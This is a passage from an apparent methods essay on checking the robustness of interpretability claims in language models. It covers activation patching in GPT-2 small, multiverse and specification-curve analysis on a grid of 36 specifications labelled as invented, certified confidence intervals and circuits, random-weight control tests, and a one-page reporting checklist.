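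Results from an SAE should include the leftover error e as a separate component. Leask and colleagues found that smaller SAEs can miss information altogether. Even a small error can point in a direction that strongly affects the output. Suppose patching the whole layer changes the logit difference by 3.0, patching all the features changes it by 2.1, and patching only the error changes it by 0.9. Ten features with a combined effect of 1.8 then account for 60% of the layer's effect, but leaving out the error would raise this figure to 86%. In a real network, the feature and error effects may not add up exactly to the layer's effect, and the difference is an interaction that should also be reported.

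### What can be compared across bases

The effect of patching a whole layer at a given position is the same in every complete basis, so researchers who disagree about features can still compare that effect. They can also compare the effects of two sets of units that span the same subspace, and check whether two mediators lead to the same predictions about new prompts.

The number of components in a circuit cannot be compared across feature bases, because one feature in a large SAE may correspond to several in a small one. Rankings and the share of the effect attributed to the "most important" unit cannot be compared either, since dividing a unit in two can lower its rank without changing the network. Two features with the same label in different SAEs need a direct test before being treated as one mediator.

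For name position in GPT-2 small, the claim about the residual stream after layer 8 holds for each choice of unit Makelov and colleagues tried. They patched the whole stream, the DAS direction, and a direction calculated from what most shifts the name movers' attention, without fitting it to the model's answers. Patching this third direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with less than 0.04 for typical random directions. The claim about MLP layer 8 fails when they patch the whole layer instead of one direction.

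## Combining the sweeps and writing the report

The sweeps over corruptions, replacement values and feature bases each changed only one choice. A claim can hold in all three and still fail when two choices change together. Suppose a component has an effect of 0.5, and the researcher treats anything below 0.2 as too small to matter. Switching the corruption lowers the effect by 0.2, and so does switching the basis. Either change alone leaves 0.3, which still supports the claim, but both together leave 0.1 if the reductions add up. The researcher has to run the combinations to find failures like this.

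### Multiverses, curves and vibration

Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it in four steps. Researchers list the decisions they could have made differently, find legitimate alternatives, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for each remaining combination. Each combination is a complete set of analysis choices, called a specification.

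The 2016 paper that introduced the term "multiverse analysis" re-examined a study of fertility, religion and politics. The study had found that women in the fertile part of their cycle were less religious if they were single and more religious if they were in a relationship (p = 0.012). Of 120 reasonable ways to process the same data, with different definitions of the fertile days or of being single, only 7 gave a significant result. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe multiverse analysis as mainly a tool for criticism. Gelman and his 2016 coauthors took the alternatives from the original investigators' own publications because they wanted to know what those investigators might realistically have done differently.

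A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices that produced each one below it. One such curve undermined a well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names do more damage. The markings become hard to read when there are many choices. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which draws curves for ten published papers, marks only the three choices that most often overturned each result.

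Epidemiologists have their own version, called vibration of effects, which is how much an association varies as the analyst changes the model, most often by adjusting for different variables. A common summary is the vibration ratio, the largest estimate divided by the smallest. *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery* fits millions of models to associations such as the one between eating carrots and eyesight, and looks for the adjusting variables responsible when models contradict each other. *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty* extends the analysis to measurement error and small samples.

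### An invented grid of 36 specifications

All the numbers in this example are invented. The claim is that the attention output of one layer helps GPT-2 small choose the right name in IOI. The researcher runs the model on 200 clean prompts, replaces the layer's output at the last position, and measures how far the logit difference falls. They consider an average effect below 0.2 too small to support the claim. They use the four corruptions common for IOI and three replacement values (matched, mean and resampled), all taken from the corrupted prompts. They patch the whole layer, a learned direction, or a group of ten SAE features.

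| Corruption | Replacement value | Whole layer | Learned direction | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the other name | Matched | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| | Mean | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| | Resampled | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Replace all three names | Matched | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| | Mean | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| | Resampled | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Replace the opening names | Matched | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
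| | Mean | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| | Resampled | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Add noise to the second "John" | Matched | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| | Mean | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| | Resampled | 0.08 | 0.21 | −0.05 |

The main specification, in the top left, gives an estimate of 0.62. The 36 estimates range from −0.08 to 0.71, with a median of 0.36. Three are negative, all from specifications that combine noise with SAE features. The vibration ratio is meaningless here because the smallest estimate is negative. Without the noise rows, it is 0.71/0.18, or about 3.9.

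The choice that matters most is the one whose options have the most widely spread averages. An analysis of variance expresses this as a share of the total variation:

| Choice | Average effect under each option | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.53, 0.40, 0.33, 0.08 | 70% |
| Feature basis | 0.35, 0.45, 0.21 | 26% |
| Replacement value | 0.39, 0.29, 0.33 | 4% |

These shares depend on which options the researcher included. Without the noise rows, the basis accounts for 54% of the variation and the corruption for 36%, so the ranking reverses.

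A single change from the main specification, switching to noise, gives 0.12, which is enough to overturn the claim. Only one of the other 27 specifications falls below 0.2. It uses SAE features, replaced opening names and the mean, and gives 0.18. It differs from the main specification in all three choices, so sweeping one choice at a time would have missed it.

The researcher can also treat the corruptions as a mixture and calculate how much weight noise would need to bring the average below 0.2. With matched values and the remaining weight split equally among the other three corruptions, noise would need 79% of the weight for the whole layer and 37% for the SAE features. No weight on noise would bring the average for the learned direction below 0.2, since noise alone gives 0.24.

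The grid omits zero as a replacement value because zeroing a component in a clean run has the same effect whichever corrupted prompt is paired with it. Including zero as a fourth value would add 12 specifications but only 3 different results.

### Why 28 out of 36 is not a probability

Of the 36 specifications, 28 (78%) give an effect of at least 0.2. Because the researcher didn't draw the specifications at random, this percentage doesn't give the probability that the claim is true or that a new analysis would support it.

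Suppose the researcher adds two more strengths of noise, and both give the same results as the first. Now 32 of the grid's 54 specifications, or 59%, support the claim. If they had instead added two more lists of names for replacing all three names, again with unchanged results, the figure would be 46 out of 54, or 85%, for the same model.

Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term from a survey of multiverse displays by Hall and colleagues. Specifications may not be equally credible, and because they share data, their agreement can look like more evidence than it is. Hall and colleagues recommend treating a result as a possible answer even if only one justified specification produces it. On that reading, the invented grid supports an effect anywhere from −0.08 to 0.71. Rohrer and colleagues accept the logic but admit that few people find the conclusion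 attractive. The range also depends heavily on the worst specification anyone is willing to call justified.

### What belongs in the same grid

The largest multiverse in this literature has 3.6 billion specifications, and the original study concluded that findings in political science lack robustness. Katrin Auspurg reanalysed it using a single estimand and found that many of the models were unjustified for that estimand and had produced much of the variation. *IPMAN* (2026) uses this case to distinguish an estimate-centric reading, which treats the spread of results as the finding, from a specification-centric reading, which examines the choices that produced the spread. Most scholars favour the specification-centric reading, but *IPMAN* argues that the usual displays don't support it well.

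Linde and colleagues use a classification by Del Giudice and Gangestad to decide what to combine. Type E decisions have equivalent options, so they belong in one multiverse. In Type N decisions, one option is better or the options have different estimands. In Type U decisions, nobody knows enough to say whether the options are equivalent. Types N and U need separate analyses. In a 960-specification study of German politicians' language, Linde and colleagues therefore drew separate curves for two statistical models with different estimands.

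By this standard, the choice of basis in the invented grid is Type N, because a whole layer and one direction within it are different mediators. The researcher should report a median for each basis (0.39 for the layer, 0.475 for the direction and 0.25 for the SAE features) instead of relying on the overall 0.36. One table can show all three medians if the claim covers all three bases. Noise is Type U until someone checks whether it damages the model, as Zhang and Nanda did by looking at the name movers' attention. If it does, the nine noise specifications are poor evidence either way. The difference between those nine and the other 27 accounts for about 57% of the variation in the grid, so this check is more useful than adding specifications.

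Rohrer and colleagues expect Type U decisions to be common, and warn that researchers could classify options according to whether they like the results. Experts can also disagree in good faith. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis of three datasets and concluded that digital technology has only a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their choices, ran their own specification curve analysis on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and their well-being.

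*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends running only specifications that fit a causal model someone will defend, then separating disagreement between causal models from disagreement within them. It re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses this way. One still looked fragile, another was unstable because of specifications that no stated causal model justified, and in the third the same estimates supported the opposite conclusion.

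### Adding sampling error

Each number in the grid is an estimate from 200 prompts. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) represents each specification's result as a probability distribution instead of a single point. If every estimate has a standard error of 0.03, then 24 specifications have a 95% interval entirely above 0.2 and 6 have one entirely below. The intervals for the other 6, including the 0.18 that seemed to contradict the claim, include 0.2.

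Ordinary intervals assume that the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance and looked at the result once. In practice, researchers check after 100 prompts, add more, and stop when the answer looks settled. They also scan many components and report the best. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that account for both practices.

The researcher first declares a distribution D of inputs and a distribution Π of interventions, and chooses a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is

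θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π

For patching, Y is the normalised recovery, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. With n tests fixed in advance, the average score is within

√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 0.030. It doesn't hold for someone who keeps checking.

A confidence sequence remains valid even if the results are checked after every test. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability 95%. The simplest way to construct one is to divide the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, using 6δ/(π²n²) at sample size n, so that the total over all n is δ. At 2,000 tests, this increases the margin from 0.030 to 0.070.

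Asiaee's preferred version is much narrower. An imaginary gambler bets against each candidate value of θ, using only past scores to decide each bet. The gambler's money is called the "e-value" in sequential testing. If the candidate is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The confidence sequence contains every candidate against which the gambler hasn't yet reached that multiple. When scores vary little, wrong candidates are excluded quickly. Asiaee tested these intervals in 500 experiments that checked the result after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the experiments.

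For IOI in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of 0.972. The betting method took 102 runs to certify that the true average was at least 0.90, and 357 to certify at least 0.95. The simpler method took 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 and had not certified 0.95 after 2,000 runs.

These figures are weak evidence about whether the 13 heads are the right ones. A circuit of three name movers recovered 0.964 and was certified at 0.95 after 840 runs. Recovery measures only what the heads can restore, and removing the name movers from an intact model barely affects the logit difference. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 can also hide failures. If a patch restores the behaviour completely on nine of ten pairs but has a recovery of −1 on the tenth, the average is 0.8, but limiting the scores raises it to 0.9.

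Asiaee's other experiment shows how much the declared distribution matters. It compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with several simplified versions of it, called abstractions, that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every retained unit had a probability p of taking its value from a different image, in both the network and the abstraction. Fidelity was how often the two then gave the same answer.

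| Abstraction with 256 units | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed units replaced by learned combinations of the others | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Random units | 0.521 | 0.954 |

At a swap probability of 0.5, no abstraction that removed any units reached 0.90. At 0.1, several did, including all three in the table. A mild enough test can therefore certify 0.90 fidelity for an abstraction that keeps a random half of the units. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

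Scanning many components requires a further correction. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides δ by the number of components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, δ falls from 0.05 to about 0.00035, and an interval computed at a fixed sample size needs about 2.3 times as many prompts to keep the same width. If the researcher corrects for all 36 specifications in the invented grid, 22 remain clearly above 0.2, 5 remain clearly below it, and 9 are undecided.

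The method also lets researchers look for counterexamples by concentrating on interventions that seem likely to fail, and reweights the results so that they still estimate θ under Π. In Asiaee's comparisons, however, plain random sampling required less testing at the median, both to certify high fidelity and to rule it out.

Asiaee states that the intervals apply to a given metric and distribution, and can't show that the metric captures the mechanism or that the abstraction has the right causal structure. In epidemiological terms, the intervals deal with sampling error and leave the estimand and the identifying assumptions to the researcher.

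### Certifying membership instead of effects

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something different, which is whether a component stays in a circuit when the dataset changes. They delete each prompt with a fixed probability, run a circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is in if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out of the circuit. The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is

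log(1.5 − τ) / log(deletion probability)

rounded down. With a deletion probability of 0.6 and τ = 0.95, their default for images, r is 1. The largest radius they report is 59, which requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples in each run.

The formula guarantees only that a component can't move from in to out, or from out to in, within this radius. That is weaker than their theorem, under which certified decisions can't change. Suppose every run includes a component, and then someone adds a prompt that makes the method drop that component whenever the prompt is present. With a deletion probability of 0.6, the new prompt is absent from 60% of runs, so the component's share falls from 100% to 60%. That is still a majority but well short of 95%, so the method would now abstain.

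Certification produced smaller circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit kept the full model's accuracy with 58% fewer connections than the smallest comparable circuit from EAP-IG. Anani and colleagues tuned the deletion probability and τ for each language task and reported the best setting, so some of the reduction may come from tuning. The 1,000 repetitions took about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run because the method reuses stored computations.

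This kind of certificate resembles a tipping point because it gives a lower bound on how many prompts must change to reverse a decision. It doesn't measure the size of a component's effect, and it applies only to one circuit-finding method with fixed settings. A component could stay in the circuit after 59 changes to the prompts but drop out under a different replacement value.

### Controls with nothing to find

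In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because a standard analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test for neural networks, in which researchers run the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism and check whether the analysis still finds one.

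The most direct control is a copy of the network with random weights. The researcher makes B such copies, applies the same method to each, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. Controls that need less compute reinitialise one block of the network, rotate its activations at random, or shuffle the labels. Partly trained checkpoints are another option.

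The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the representations of individual words and remains after passing through random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in its input.

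Full randomisation is a weaker control for patching. A network with random weights can't do IOI, so patching hardly changes its logit difference, and almost any head in the trained model will show a larger effect. Normalised recovery is an even worse measure here, because it divides by a total effect close to zero. The control has to match what could have gone wrong. A direction found by a search should be compared with directions found by the same search on coin-toss labels, and a chosen set of heads should be compared with random sets of the same size.

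The paper describes these controls as needing little compute, since 20 random copies are enough for one test. Scanning 144 heads with Bonferroni's correction would take 2,879 copies. Comparing each head with the largest effect of any head in each random copy requires fewer, because this comparison already accounts for testing many heads.

Even with a good control, researchers can't choose between two explanations that both work. In the paper's smallest example, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case, either of two units is enough to produce the output. A search for the smallest circuit will arbitrarily return one of them, although the accurate report is that either unit suffices. Denoising each unit separately shows that both affect the output.

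### A one-page report

*A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (Lee, Cashin and colleagues, 2021) presents AGReMA, a checklist for mediation studies in medical research. Its development began with an overview of 54 systematic reviews, which showed that incomplete reporting made mediation studies hard to interpret or reproduce. Nineteen experts then rated possible items over three rounds. The full checklist has 25 items, and a 9-item short form covers papers in which mediation is a secondary topic.

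The items include the effect of interest, the causal assumptions, any registered protocol, and the results of sensitivity analyses. Authors who registered no protocol are to declare the analysis exploratory. Published studies often omit these items. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that most studies included a diagram of their causal model but left out possible confounders, and that most cited no protocol for the mediation analysis.

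VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues (2022), in *A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses*, present AGReMA as an aid to reflection and not a requirement for every paper. That seems right for interpretability too, where much work is exploratory. One part of AGReMA is a poor model, though. The short form omits both items on sensitivity analysis, which are the ones a patching study most needs. This form keeps them and fits on a page, with entries from the invented example:

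| Entry | What to write | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, with the smallest effect that would support it | One layer's attention output helps GPT-2 small choose the right name in IOI, by at least 0.2 in logit difference |
| Estimand | The prompts, the component and position, the replacement value, the metric, and whether the patched run uses the clean or corrupted prompt | Average fall in logit difference on clean prompts from 20 templates, with the whole layer's last-position output taken from the matched prompt that repeats the other name |
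| Choices fixed in advance | The main specification, all the options, the exclusion rules, and anything changed later | All 36 specifications; noise results count only if the name movers still favour one name; no later changes |
| Sweeps | Every result with an interval, averages for each option, and controls | Main result 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68); range −0.08 to 0.71; corruption matters most; search on coin-toss labels found no direction above 0.05 |
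| Tipping points | The smallest change that overturns the claim, for single choices and combinations | Noise alone; otherwise all three choices together; noise at 79% of the mixture for the whole layer |
| Failures | Excluded prompts, crashed runs, and searches that found nothing | 12 of 212 prompts excluded because the model chose the wrong name; one of five direction searches failed on new names |
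| Cost | Model runs and any training | 17,800 runs and five direction searches; SAE already available |

The failures entry is easy to neglect. In Linde and colleagues' study of politicians' language, one language model failed to classify more than half of the sentences in every specification that used it, and the missing sentences were unevenly spread across the political parties being compared. Dropping those sentences without reporting it would have biased the result. The equivalent in patching is excluding prompts that the model gets wrong. This is common and often sensible, but it narrows the claim to prompts the model gets right.

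AGReMA has no item for compute, but reporting it lets readers judge whether limited compute explains a small grid and whether they could repeat the work. The 17,800 runs consist of 200 clean runs, 800 corrupted runs, 4,800 patched runs with matched or mean values, and 12,000 with five resampled values per prompt. This takes little compute for GPT-2 small. For a much larger model, one could follow Linde and colleagues' advice to choose a few important specifications and register them in advance.

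### How such a report can mislead

A researcher can choose a grid of specifications whose results are bound to agree. Linde and colleagues give the extreme case of averaging a billion observations a million times, leaving out a different one near the average each time. A patching study could do much the same by using twelve lists of names but only one corruption. If the spread is narrow, readers have reason to look at the options before the results and check whether they include any that changed the answer in earlier work. For IOI, a grid in which every corruption removes the repeated name omits the comparison that moved L5H5 out of the top 26. Critics can do the opposite and fill a grid with poor specifications until a sound result looks fragile. Readers can recognize this when the failures disappear after they remove one option that nobody would defend.

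Authors may also leave out a whole grid of results if the multiverse doesn't support their conclusion, as Rohrer and colleagues point out. A registered list of specifications is the best protection. Without one, the reader can at least multiply the numbers of options and compare the product with the number of results shown. If a paper describes four corruptions, three replacement values and three bases but shows 31 results, five of the 36 combinations are unaccounted for.

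The share of specifications that support a claim doesn't show where the failures are. Here the share is 78%, and seven of the eight failures involved noise, but it would also be 78% if the eight were scattered over the grid. Scattered failures suggest that the effect is close to the threshold, whereas clustered ones suggest that the claim needs a condition. Averages for each option distinguish the two patterns. If a paper gives only the share, the reader can't tell which pattern is present and should treat the claim as untested outside the main specification.

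It is easy to treat a threshold as a pass mark. Some authors treat an E-value of 1.25 as evidence of causation, and an overlap of 0.8 between circuits or a certified recovery of 0.95 could be treated the same way. The quickest check is to ask what else would pass. A random half of a layer's units passes at 0.90 fidelity under mild swaps, and a circuit with a single connection passes at 0.8 overlap. If a paper doesn't report a control's score on the same scale, readers can't tell whether the threshold was hard to reach.
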